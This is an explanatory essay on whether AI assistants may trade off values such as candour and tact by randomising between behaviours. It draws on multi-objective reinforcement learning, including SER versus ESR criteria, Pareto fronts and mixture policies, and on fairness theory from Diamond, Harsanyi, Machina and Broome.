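# Whether AI systems may trade off values by randomising between behaviours

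## Two ways to balance values: a mixture or a compromise

Developers want AI assistants to respect several values at once, but these values sometimes conflict. For example, a user might ask an assistant to judge a business plan with a serious flaw, such as a sales forecast that only works if almost every customer renews each year. A candid assistant would tell the user that the forecast will not hold, while a tactful one would spare the feelings of someone who has put months into the plan. An assistant that talks with many such users can give all of them the same partly candid, partly tactful answer. It can also be fully candid with some and fully tactful with the rest, choosing at random who gets which answer. Whether the second approach is acceptable is a question partly for decision theory and the ethics of lotteries, and partly for multi-objective reinforcement learning, the branch of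 machine learning that uses rewards to train systems to pursue several goals together.

An *interaction* is one complete conversation or task with one user, called an episode in reinforcement learning. A *policy* is a rule that determines how the system responds in each situation, and it may choose among responses with set probabilities. A *per-interaction compromise* is a single behaviour that partly serves each value and is the same in every interaction of the same kind. A *mixture policy* picks one of several behaviours at random at the start of an interaction and keeps to it throughout.

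The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) explains that a mixture picks a behaviour at random before each episode and keeps to it throughout, because a system that switched halfway would probably act erratically. An assistant that harshly criticised the forecast in one paragraph and praised it in the next would serve neither value. The simplest mixture is a coin toss between two behaviours. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), a paper on planning when the agent sees only part of its situation, calls the smallest number of non-random policies needed to build a mixture its *degree*, so the coin toss has degree two.

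### Randomising and adapting

Mixing is easy to confuse with adapting to the user. Suppose an assistant is blunt with people who ask for bluntness and gentle with everyone else. A log of its conversations might show blunt and gentle replies in equal numbers, just as the log of a mixture would. But the assistant isn't choosing at random, because another user who made the same request in the same circumstances would get the same treatment. Specialists call such a policy deterministic, since a given situation always leads to the same action. In a stochastic policy, the situation determines only the probability of each action.

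To tell a mixture from a compromise, one can rerun the conversation with the same information, including the plan, the wording of the request and whatever the assistant knows about the user. If the behaviour can still change, the policy randomises. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two runs will rarely match word for word. The relevant test is whether the assistant names the flaw in both.

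An assistant can also adapt during a single conversation. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe a case where the aim is to make the lower of two running totals as high as possible. If the totals so far are (5, 0), a step worth (0, 5) is better than one worth (4, 4), because it evens them out. If they are (3, 3), the step worth (4, 4) is better. The best action depends on the totals so far, and choosing it involves no randomising. An assistant that spends ten minutes on the faults of a plan and then turns encouraging is doing much the same.

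### The scores

Suppose we score each answer to the business-plan request out of 10, first for candour and then for tact. The candid answer says outright that the forecast is unrealistic and the business will probably lose money, and it scores (10, 2). The evasive answer praises the research and the layout but doesn't mention the forecast, and it scores (2, 10). The guarded compromise says the renewal figures "may deserve a second look" and moves on, and it scores (5, 5). An assistant that tosses a fair coin to choose between the candid and evasive answers is using a half-and-half mixture, which scores (6, 6) on average.

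These numbers are assumed rather than measured, and the example depends most on the compromise's low score. If a writer found an answer worth (7, 7), the mixture would have no advantage. The example assumes that no such answer is available.

One option *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates, so switching from one of them to gain on one value means losing on another. The candid answer is less tactful than the compromise, and the evasive answer is less candid than the compromise, so neither pure answer dominates it and all three single answers lie on the front.

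A designer who ranks answers by a weighted sum will never choose the compromise. If candour has weight $w$ and tact has weight $1 - w$, the candid answer scores $2 + 8w$, the evasive answer scores $10 - 8w$, and the compromise scores 5 whatever $w$ is. With equal weights, the candid and evasive answers each score 6, and with any other weights one of them scores more than 6. As the designer raises $w$ from 0 to 1, the top-ranked answer switches directly from evasive to candid at $w = 1/2$.

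An option of this kind is an *unsupported point*, meaning that it lies on the Pareto front but no weighted sum of the values ranks it first. The literature contains several conflicting definitions of "supported", as *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) notes, but the compromise is unsupported under the definition in *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), which uses this criterion. On a plot of candour against tact, the compromise falls below the straight line from (10, 2) to (2, 10). *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes software for exploring such trade-offs, places supported points on the outer boundary of the region that such lines enclose, and warns that the weighted-sum method can miss every other point on the front.

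The same pattern occurs with values other than candour and tact. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example with four options and a single choice to make. One option is worth (1, 0) and another (0.5, 0.5). A third, worth (0.65, 0.3), is on the Pareto front, but for every weight one of the first two beats it. Roijers and his co-authors describe a more familiar version, in which a mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site that has both but less in total. They suppose that the owner prefers the site with both because it goes some way towards pleasing clients who want different things. That site is not the most valuable at any pair of prices, so they conclude that the owner's preference cannot be a weighted sum and must be non-linear.

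Somebody who wants the guarded answer for the business plan is in the owner's position, and so, less obviously, is somebody who wants the mixture. With equal weights, the mixture scores 6, the same as each of the two pure answers. With any other weights, it scores lower than one of them, so a weighted sum never gives a reason to toss the coin.

### Where mixture policies came from

Researchers in this field introduced mixtures to reach trade-offs that no single policy gives. Roijers and his co-authors credit the idea to a 2009 paper by Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley and two colleagues, and illustrate it with an example adapted from White (1982). A system acts repeatedly, and at each step it can collect (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). Always taking (1, 1) is a compromise that neither extreme dominates. A policy that picks one extreme at random at the start and keeps to it averages 1.5 per step on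 each objective, compared with 1 for the compromise, and the business-plan scores follow the same pattern.

In the business-plan case, any mixture that gives the candid answer with a probability between 3/8 and 5/8 has a higher average than the compromise on both values. So if mixtures are allowed and options are judged by their averages, the compromise is no longer on the Pareto front. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024) state the general result in *Divide and Conquer*: if decision-makers allow stochastic policies, the front is convex, so it has no dents where a compromise like this one could lie. They add that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety or accountability, and the front can then have dents again. Whether the compromise is sensible or wasteful therefore depends on first deciding whether randomising is allowed.

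A published test problem illustrates how much mixing can gain. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) uses a small game, Space Traders, in which an agent takes a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment. For each leg, the agent chooses among three ways of travelling that differ in speed and risk. The goal is the shortest average time among policies that succeed on at least 88% of trips. The best of the nine deterministic policies succeeds on 90% of trips and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Going by the paper's averages, a mixture of two other policies does better. On one trip in five, the agent travels the slow, certain way in both directions (100% success, 22 units). On the other four, it teleports out and returns the certain way (85%, 8.5 units). The mixture succeeds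 on exactly 88% of trips and takes 11.2 units on average.

### Averaging before or after judging

Each trip in that game either succeeds or fails, so the 88% target applies only over the long run. Similarly, the mixture in the business-plan case averages (6, 6), but no user ever receives an answer worth (6, 6). Whether that matters depends on whether we judge how good each result is before averaging over interactions or after.

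Write $\mathbf{r}$ for the pair of scores from one interaction, $\pi$ for the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over interactions, and $u$ for a *utility function*, which turns a pair of scores into a single number for how good that pair is. The *utility of the average*, which the field calls scalarised expected returns or SER, takes the average of each value first and judges the averages. The *average of the utilities*, or expected scalarised returns (ESR), judges each interaction by its own results and then averages the judgements:

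$$\text{SER}(\pi) = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r} \mid \pi]\big), \qquad \text{ESR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{r}) \mid \pi\big].$$

The textbook versions use a sum of rewards over time steps in place of $\mathbf{r}$. If a conversation gets one pair of scores at the end, the sum is that pair.

Someone who thinks an answer is only as good as its weaker side could instead use the lower of the two scores as utility. SER then gives the mixture 6, because its average scores are 6 and 6. ESR gives it 2, because it applies the utility to each answer before averaging, and the candid and evasive answers both have 2 as their lower score. The compromise gets 5 under both SER and ESR, because every interaction is the same.

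| Behaviour | Average (candour, tact) | Equal-weight sum | SER, lower score | ESR, lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | (10, 2) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Evasive | (2, 10) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Guarded compromise | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half-and-half mixture | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

With the same scores and the same utility function, SER ranks the mixture first and ESR ranks the compromise first. The two criteria can disagree only when the utility function is non-linear. If it is a weighted sum, they always agree, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Under ESR, a mixture can never beat all of its component behaviours, whatever the utility function, because its ESR is an average of theirs and so cannot exceed the highest of them. On scores alone, then, a mixture can beat every individual behaviour only for someone who applies a non-linear utility function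 to average scores, as SER does.

The right criterion depends on what the policy is for. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals on some days make up for late ones on others, and SER is the right measure. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed on its own, so ESR is the right measure. Ding and his co-authors give the example of a patient weighing a cure against its side effects, who cares about the outcome of this treatment, not the average over other patients. Most work in multi-objective reinforcement learning uses SER, while Hayes and colleagues report that ESR is more common in game theory.

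An assistant does not fit either case neatly. The same commuter has both the early and the late days, whereas the candid and evasive answers to business plans mostly go to different people, and a founder who gets an evasive answer is not compensated by the candid answer another founder received. For the developer, however, the same policy runs a million times, and the average over those runs is a real quantity. Both descriptions are true of the same system, so the technology alone does not determine whether to use SER or ESR.

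A *floor* is a kind of non-linear utility that sets a minimum standard on each value for every interaction. With a floor of 4 on both candour and tact, the guarded compromise passes every time. The mixture fails in every conversation, on tact when the coin toss gives the candid answer and on candour when it gives the evasive one, even though its averages are comfortably above the floor. The 88% target in Space Traders constrains the average and permits any given trip to fail, so it is not a floor.

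### Chances and outcomes

SER and ESR concern how much of each value the policy delivers. They don't cover whether the policy treats the people it affects equally, which also depends on when one assesses it.

*Ex ante fairness* is fairness in the chances people have before the random draw. The half-and-half mixture meets this standard because every founder who submits the flawed plan has the same one-in-two chance of a candid answer.

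*Ex post fairness* is fairness in what people receive after the draw. The mixture is unfair in this sense whenever two founders with identical plans get answers that score 10 and 2 on candour, and only one of them learns that the forecast is wrong.

These tests differ from SER and ESR, as a small change to the policy shows. Suppose the assistant stops flipping a coin and instead alternates, giving candid answers to odd-numbered users and evasive answers to even-numbered ones. The averages stay at (6, 6), so SER with the lower-score utility still gives 6. But a founder who is fortieth in the queue now has no chance of a candid answer, so founders no longer have the equal chances that the coin gave them. The guarded compromise gives every founder the same chances and the same result, but it scores one point less on each value than the mixture does on average.

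## The case for mixing: the average result is what counts

People who judge an assistant by its average results see the point that the guarded compromise loses on each value as pure waste.

### White's example

In White's example, as Roijers and colleagues adapt it, the actions are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the system tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the first two, it averages (1.5, 1.5) per step. More generally, if it picks (3, 0) with probability $p$ and (0, 3) otherwise, the averages are $3p$ and $3(1-p)$. Both exceed the 1 that the third action gives for any $p$ between 1/3 and 2/3.

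White's own point was about taking turns rather than chance. A system can alternate between (3, 0) and (0, 3) within a single run and needs no coin. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number below 1. Always taking (1, 1) is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ on each value, and alternating is worth

$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right).$$

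Alternating always delivers the second value one step late, so it does better on both values only when $\gamma$ is above 1/2. The coin toss does better on both for any $\gamma$, because discounting reduces the returns of every policy that repeats one action by the same factor.

Alternating and tossing a coin also differ in how much averaging the person judging them must accept. Besides SER and ESR, *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, applying the utility function at every step. The table below applies all three to White's example, with the lower of the two values as the utility. The figures are undiscounted averages per step over runs with an even number of steps.

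| Policy | Judged at each step | Judged on each run (ESR) | Judged on the average of all runs (SER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternate (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Toss a coin at the start | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Alternating does well as long as good and bad steps within one run offset each other. With the coin toss, the offsetting has to happen across separate runs, which for an assistant are mostly conversations with different people. So the case for mixing depends on the last column.

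### How mixtures reach every trade-off

Roijers and colleagues give a more general result than White's example, crediting it to Vamplew's 2009 paper. It covers problems that run indefinitely with discounting, and it concerns the non-random policies that each rank first under some weighted sum of the values. For any other policy, however complicated or random, some mixture of these does at least as well on the average of every value. Mixtures of top-ranked policies therefore reach every Pareto-optimal average.

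The proof starts by plotting each policy's averages as a point. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, so mixing fills the gaps between the top-ranked policies and produces a continuous surface. With two values, the surface is a chain of line segments. Any policy below the surface is worse than some mixture on it. A policy above the surface would, for some set of weights, have a higher weighted sum than every point on it. But for every set of weights, some non-random policy scores at least as high as any other policy, and the surface includes that non-random policy. So no policy can lie above the surface.

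Roijers and colleagues also warn that one should mix only *adjacent* policies, meaning those whose connecting line lies on the surface. Suppose a writer did find an answer to the business-plan request worth (7, 7). The candid, balanced and evasive answers would then each rank first for some weights, and the surface would run from (10, 2) to (7, 7) to (2, 10). A coin toss between candid and evasive would still average (6, 6), a point worse than the balanced answer on both values. A developer who wants more candour than 7 should mix the candid answer with the balanced one. An equal mix averages (8.5, 4.5), whereas a mix of candid and evasive answers with the same candour scores only 3.5 for tact.

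*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves a related result for long-run averages per step. If a user's satisfaction depends only on these averages, and rises whenever one of them improves, the best policy needs to mix at most as many deterministic policies as there are values. For candour and tact, this means randomising between at most two behaviours, with suitably chosen probabilities.

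Luo and Pappas also find that neighbouring corners of the front correspond to policies that differ in only one situation. A system can reach any average between two such corners by randomising only in that situation, with a fresh draw each time it comes up. The right probability depends on how often each policy leads to the situation. Suppose a system is in that situation 20% of the time under one policy and 40% under the other. By their formula, the system must follow the first policy on one visit in three, rather than one in two, to reach an average halfway between the corners.

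### When randomising is strictly better

It doesn't follow that everyone gains by randomising. Under ESR nobody does, and the proof takes one line. If a mixture uses behaviours $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, each interaction comes from exactly one of them, so

$$\text{ESR}(\text{mixture}) = \sum_{i} p_i\,\text{ESR}(\pi_i) \le \max_i\, \text{ESR}(\pi_i).$$

The score is linear in the probabilities, so moving probability towards the best behaviour never lowers it. The mixture scores as well as the best behaviour only if every behaviour it uses is tied for best. A weighted sum of the averages is also linear in the probabilities.

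*AETDICE* (2026), a paper on learning with non-linear goals, gives a small example in which the two criteria lead to different policies. The utility is the sum of the logarithms of two rewards, which favours balanced results. Two extreme actions each score $\log 9$ and a middle action scores $\log 16$. Under ESR the best policy always takes the middle action, while under SER it takes each extreme half the time. The business-plan example gives the same result. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the candid and evasive answers each get $\log 20$ and the guarded compromise gets $\log 25$. Mixing the candid and evasive answers equally gets $\log 36$ if we average the scores first, but only $\log 20$ if we judge each answer separately.

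The utility has to reward balance as well as being non-linear. Somebody who cares only about the higher of the two scores also has a non-linear utility, but gives the candid answer 10 and the mixture 6. Many functions that reward balance are *concave*, which means that the average of two results scores at least as much as the average of their separate scores.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use concave functions to handle fairness between objectives, where each objective can stand for a different user's interests. Their main example is the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the results from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. They prove that for a concave welfare function, some stochastic policy has welfare at least as high as the best deterministic policy.

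The inequality is weak, so it would hold even if randomising never helped. A deterministic policy is a stochastic policy that gives one action probability 1, so the best deterministic policy already satisfies the inequality. Whether randomising brings a strict gain depends on the options available. With a weight of 0.7 on the lower average and 0.3 on the higher, the candid and evasive answers each score 4.4, the guarded compromise 5 and the half-and-half mixture 6, so randomising is strictly better. If the answer worth (7, 7) exists, it scores 7 and no mixture beats it.

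Siddique and colleagues also ran experiments in three simulated settings: protecting two interacting species, gathering resources on a grid and advertising seven products. They compared two of their own learning methods, one that chose actions deterministically and one that drew them from learned probabilities. They measured hypervolume, among other things, which grows as a set of policies covers more and better trade-offs. It was higher for the random method in the species task (29,100 against 23,400) and the gathering task (2.44 million against 2.04 million). In the advertising task the two methods scored almost the same (10.62 billion against 10.51 billion), with a reported spread of more than 2 billion on each figure. The random method drew its actions afresh during a run, so these gains support randomising in general more than a single draw at the start.

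### Limits on an average

Randomising can also help somebody who simply wants as much candour as possible, provided there is a limit on the average of another value. Suppose the developer requires tact to average at least 6. If the assistant is candid with probability $p$ and evasive otherwise, its averages are

$$\text{tact} = 10 - 8p, \qquad \text{candour} = 2 + 8p.$$

The limit allows any $p$ up to 1/2, and candour rises with $p$, so the best choice is to be candid exactly half the time. Candour then averages 6. The evasive answer is the only single answer that meets the limit, and it scores 2 for candour, a third of the mixture's average.

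Including the guarded compromise in the mixture would make the average result worse. The candid and evasive scores each add up to 12, while the compromise's add up to 10, so every conversation that uses the compromise lowers the total by two points. The compromise also does worse under a looser limit. If tact has to average only 5, the compromise qualifies with a candour of 5, but an assistant that is candid in five of every eight conversations and evasive in the rest also averages 5 for tact and reaches 7 for candour.

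A limit of this kind works differently from a weight because, as Roijers and colleagues point out, any policy that breaks a limit ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. They also report a result by Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) that if some policy can meet all $M$ limits, a system needs at most $M$ random actions, after which it can act deterministically. With a single limit on tact, one random choice is enough.

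In a commuting example from *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a solo taxi ride costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while the train costs 5 and takes 30. The survey describes commuters who want to keep to a monthly budget and arrive on time at least 75% of the time. If only the taxi arrives on time, a commuter who takes it three days out of four and the train on the fourth meets the punctuality target at an average cost of 16.25, instead of 20 for a taxi every day. Averaging over the month makes sense here because the same person pays for the taxis and puts up with the late arrivals.

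Mixing can improve even on a deterministic policy that already meets its target. For Space Traders, *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a mixture that uses a fast, riskier policy on 65% of trips and a slow one that always succeeds on the other 35%. The mixture succeeds on 90.25% of trips and takes about 13.2 units of time on average, compared with 90% and 14.5 for the best deterministic policy.

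### A machine that serves two parties

The values in conflict may also belong to different people. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them, such as two countries with a powerful AI system or a couple with a household robot. If they can't agree on a policy, each may build its own machine, which could lead to an arms race between countries. Critch therefore looks for Pareto-optimal policies, treating each party's expected utility as one of the values.

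He assumes that at or before its first action, the machine can generate and store random numbers, called a *random seed*. It can then follow one policy with a set probability and another policy otherwise, without ever switching afterwards. Under this assumption, he proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. The proof depends on mixing because mixing makes the set of achievable results convex, and every Pareto optimal point in a convex set maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. Without mixing, an unsupported point like the guarded compromise would be a counterexample.

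Critch's draw happens once in the machine's working life, whereas an assistant draws again for every conversation. His two parties therefore can't rely on good and bad draws evening out. They accept the draw because the numbers being averaged are their own utilities, which in the standard theory of choice under risk already reflect how each party feels about gambles. A party that dreads being shut out can give that outcome a very low utility. The scores for candour and tact aren't guaranteed to reflect feelings about gambles in this way. A founder might well prefer a certain 5 for candour to an even chance of 10 or 2, although the gamble averages 6.

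Critch shows that when the parties also disagree about how the world works, a Pareto-optimal machine gradually gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If the parties start with equal weights, and one thought an observation 80% likely while the other thought it 20% likely, the first party will have four times the weight of the second after the observation occurs. An agreement that looked good to both parties in advance can thus leave one of them with very little, even without a coin toss.

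### Targets met in expectation

A developer could set a target for the averages rather than maximise each value. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, propose agents that work this way, partly because an agent that maximises a badly specified goal may take extreme or nonsensical actions. The user chooses several measurements and a convex region (the *aspiration set*) in which their expected totals should fall. Suppose the target for business plans is an average of 5.5 to 6.5 on both candour and tact. None of the three single answers meets this target, but an assistant that is candid with a probability between 7/16 and 9/16 does.

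For longer tasks, the algorithm starts from a few deterministic reference policies (three if there are two measurements) whose results surround a point in the target region. At each step it picks one candidate action freely and one in the direction of each reference policy, and gives each candidate its own target for the rest of the task. It then makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible while keeping the probability-weighted average of these targets within the current target. It draws an action, then repeats the process using that action's target for the next step. The expected totals are guaranteed to meet the original target if that target is achievable and the algorithm has an accurate model of a finite environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

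Dima and colleagues extend the method to probabilities by counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A developer could ask that at least half of founders hear outright that the forecast is unrealistic and that at most half get a harsh answer. The fair coin meets both targets exactly. The method guarantees nothing about any particular founder, but they suggest ways to reduce the variance, such as preferring actions whose own targets lie close to the overall one. They also regard random choice among adequate actions as a safety measure in itself, because an action picked at random is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

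### An average that nobody receives

The obvious objection is that the average result may be one that nobody gets. If candour averages 6 across all founders, that doesn't help a founder who got the evasive answer decide whether to launch. Roijers and colleagues, whose survey contains the general case for mixtures, accept that it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* presents a mixture for Space Traders, then similarly cautions that the more consistent results of a deterministic policy may be preferable for many problems.

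Defenders of mixing can reply that the operator of a large system, unlike any one user, can count on the average. Each candour score in the mixture is 4 points away from the average of 6, so with independent coin tosses the average over $n$ conversations typically differs from 6 by about $4/\sqrt{n}$. That is 4 points for a single founder, 0.4 over 100 conversations and 0.004 over a million. The operator is often also responsible for the average. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that aims to reduce both travel times and pollution. Each commuter cares mainly about her own journey, but air quality depends on the emissions of the whole network, which only the operator can control.

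This reply is right about pollution, but it supports mixing less often than it seems. If the operator pays a fixed price for each unit of pollution and puts a fixed price on each lost hour, the total cost is a weighted sum of pollution and lost hours, and some non-random plan is at least as good as any mixture. The operator gains from mixing only if something makes the problem non-linear, such as a cap on average emissions.

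The reply is also weaker when the values are candour and tact, because most of the harm falls on particular people. A lender that sends all its applicants to the assistant may care only about how many founders with hopeless forecasts go ahead, but the founders care about which of them weren't warned, and the total doesn't show that.

Even if an operator is right to care only about averages, that is no particular reason to flip a coin. Alternating the two behaviours from one founder to the next would produce the same averages with less weekly variation. An operator who chooses by chance needs another reason, such as the idea that every founder has an equal claim to the candid answer.

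## The case for mixing: a fair chance for each claim

One reason for an operator to choose by chance rather than by turns comes from a long dispute in welfare economics. The dispute is about whether a fair lottery can be better than every outcome it might produce, because it gives even the eventual losers a chance of winning.

### Diamond's example

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, considers a government that can give an indivisible good to one of two people, here called Ann and Ben, who are alike in every relevant way. It can either give the good to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving it to Ann produces utilities of 1 for her and 0 for Ben, while the coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 1/2. The expected total is 1 in both cases, but Diamond thinks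 the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a chance.

This judgement conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. One of the theory's axioms is *independence*. Take any options $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ and any probability $p$ above zero. Then

$$X \succsim Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pX + (1-p)Z \;\succsim\; pY + (1-p)Z,$$

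where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". The idea is that $Z$ is equally likely on both sides, so it shouldn't affect the comparison between $X$ and $Y$.

Let $X$ be Ann getting the good and $Y$ be Ben getting it. The government is indifferent between them. An equal chance of $X$ and $X$ is just $X$, so Ann gets the good for certain. An equal chance of $Y$ and $X$ is the coin toss. By the independence axiom, the government must also be indifferent between giving Ann the good for certain and tossing the coin, so anyone who strictly prefers the coin toss violates the axiom.

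### What the coin adds

Diamond was criticising a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that society's preferences obey expected utility theory and the Pareto principle, which favours an option whenever everybody prefers it. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Fleurbaey points out in *Assessing risky social situations* that people who care about equality therefore have to give up one of the two assumptions. Those who side with Diamond keep the Pareto principle and object to inequality in people's expected utilities.

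Someone who cares about giving people a fair chance could, for example, multiply the two people's expected utilities. Handing the good to Ann then scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin for it scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is the utility of the average (SER), applied to people instead of values. Someone who cares about equality in what people actually receive would instead multiply the utilities after the toss, which gives zero whoever wins.

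Defenders of Harsanyi's approach can reply that a coin toss matters only through its effects. It may stop officials from favouring their friends, or leave the loser less resentful. These effects are part of the outcome, so expected utility theory can already count them. If the outcomes are still equally good after counting them, then on this view tossing the coin is permissible but no better than handing the good to Ann, because either way one person gets the good and the other doesn't.

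Diamond's supporters can use the same method to defend tossing a coin. If being passed over without a chance is itself a harm, then Ben losing a fair toss is a better outcome than Ben never being considered. Preferring the toss then doesn't violate independence, because the two ways of losing are different outcomes. The drawback is that the value of an outcome now depends on how it came about. If every preference for a procedure can become part of the outcome in this way, the independence axiom rules out very little.

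Another way to defend the coin toss is to drop the assumption that individuals value chances by their expected utility. A half chance of a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If the kidney were worth 1 to each of two patients and a half chance of it were worth 0.6, tossing a coin would be worth 1.2 in total, and giving the kidney to one of them would be worth 1. A planner who only adds up what the options are worth to people beforehand would then prefer the coin toss. But this defence depends on how the patients feel about chances, so it doesn't support a lottery among people who would rather have certainty.

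Critch's result on a machine that serves two parties leaves the same question open. When the parties share beliefs, the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. If Ann and Ben owned the machine jointly with equal weights, serving Ann, serving Ben and tossing a coin of any bias would all be Pareto optimal. They would need a separate idea of fairness to choose a fair coin.

### Why the mother doesn't toss again

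People who break independence also face a problem over time. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) illustrates it with a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Suppose her daughter wins the toss. Her son can now point out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again. If that argument works once, it works for the loser of every later toss, and nobody ever gets the treat.

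The mother refuses because her son has already had his chance. To her, giving her daughter the treat after a fair toss is different from giving it without one.

The son's argument relies on *consequentialism*, which in decision theory means choosing at each point by looking only at what can still happen. His mother also considers the past, so she can carry out her original plan. Critics had argued that people who break independence change their minds partway through a plan, and that others can exploit this by selling them a series of bets that is sure to lose. Machina answered that these critics assume consequentialism, which is independence applied over time, and so take for granted the principle in dispute. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports his answer and describes it as quite compelling.

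The mother can refuse a second toss only because she remembers the first. An assistant with no memory of past conversations cannot do the same, so a founder who dislikes one answer can submit the plan again. With a new draw each time, a founder who submits it three times has a 7/8 chance of getting the candid answer at least once, compared with 1/2 for a founder who submits it once. To keep the chances equal, the developer would have to draw once for each founder and store the result, as Critch's machine stores its random seed. But a founder who drew the evasive answer would then get it every time she asked.

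### Fairness within one decision-maker

Some writers on decision theory apply Diamond's intuition to a single agent with several goals. Under their rule, *geometric rationality*, the agent calculates each option's expected score on each goal, then ranks the options by the geometric mean of those scores. With two equally weighted goals, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two scores, so the option with the largest product ranks first.

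Defenders of the rule illustrate it with a couple choosing where to live. He wants to move to Boston and she wants to move to Atlanta. There is an 80% chance that he will get a job in California, his first choice, and if he does, they will certainly move there. The utilities in the first three rows of this table are assumed, and the last two rows follow from them.

| Option | His expected utility | Hers | Product |
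|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Atlanta | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| California if he gets the job, otherwise Boston | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| California if he gets the job, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.6 | 13.1 |

If Boston and Atlanta were the only options, the couple would choose Boston. With an 80% chance of the job in California, the best plan is to fall back on Atlanta, because he already does so well if he gets the job. This breaks independence, since adding the same chance of California to both cities reverses the couple's preference between them. If he doesn't get the job, the couple still move to Atlanta and turn down any offer to switch to Boston. Like the mother, they count the chance as something he has already had, even though he didn't get the job.

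One objection is that the couple could do better with a side payment. If he can compensate her for living in Boston, they may both prefer that to Atlanta. The argument therefore works best when the parties can't compensate each other. Another objection is that this rule settles disputes between two people, and there is no reason to expect it to behave like one person's preferences.

The rule ranks the half-and-half mixture of candour and tact first, just as the sum of logarithms does for average scores. For the couple, the calculation has a further justification, because each partner can complain of being left out. A fairness argument for mixing candour and tact has to identify people who could complain if either value were left out.

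### Claims and their strength

The philosopher and economist John Broome developed a theory of fairness based on claims. In his theory, a *claim* is a duty owed to a particular person, so not every reason to give someone something is a claim. An orchestra may have a reason to lend its best violin to its best player because audiences will enjoy the concert, but she has a claim to the violin only if the orchestra owes it to her, for example because of a promise.

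Broome (1991) argues in *Fairness* that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. This is impossible when the good can't be divided, because one person gets all of it and the others get none. Sharadin (2016) describes Broome's solution, in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, as a weighted lottery, which substitutes for satisfying the claims themselves. Suppose a charity can offer two sessions with a human adviser, and three founders have claims of strength 5, 3 and 2. Their proportional shares of the two sessions are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, so the founder with the strongest claim is certain to get a session, and the others have a 60% and a 40% chance of getting the second.

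Critics object that hardly anyone could calculate these weights. It would be hard to decide, for example, how much mortgaging her house strengthens a founder's claim. Fairness can also lead to worse outcomes. If a rescuer can save either one person or a group of five, a fair coin gives all six the same chance but saves three people on average, while always choosing the group saves five.

Broome judges fairness by comparing people's shares, whatever their size. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, he holds that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all receive the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Any duty to satisfy their claims therefore needs a basis other than fairness. In Diamond's example, the government could be perfectly fair by destroying the good, but it tosses a coin because it also wants somebody to have it.

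If every founder with the flawed forecast has an equal claim to candour, giving all of them the guarded answer is perfectly fair by Broome's standard, and so is giving all of them the evasive answer. Tossing a coin is less fair than either, because some founders get 10 for candour and others get 2. Broome's theory therefore supports choosing by lot only if the operator has already decided to give founders different answers, and the case for that decision still depends on the extra point that the mixture gains on each value.

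The theory does help an operator choose between randomising answers and alternating them in order of arrival. Alternating between candid and evasive answers also gives founders equal chances if their order of arrival is effectively random and nobody knows the pattern. But founders who discover the pattern could time their requests to get the answer they want. Randomising is more useful the more reason people have to suspect that the order of arrival favours somebody.

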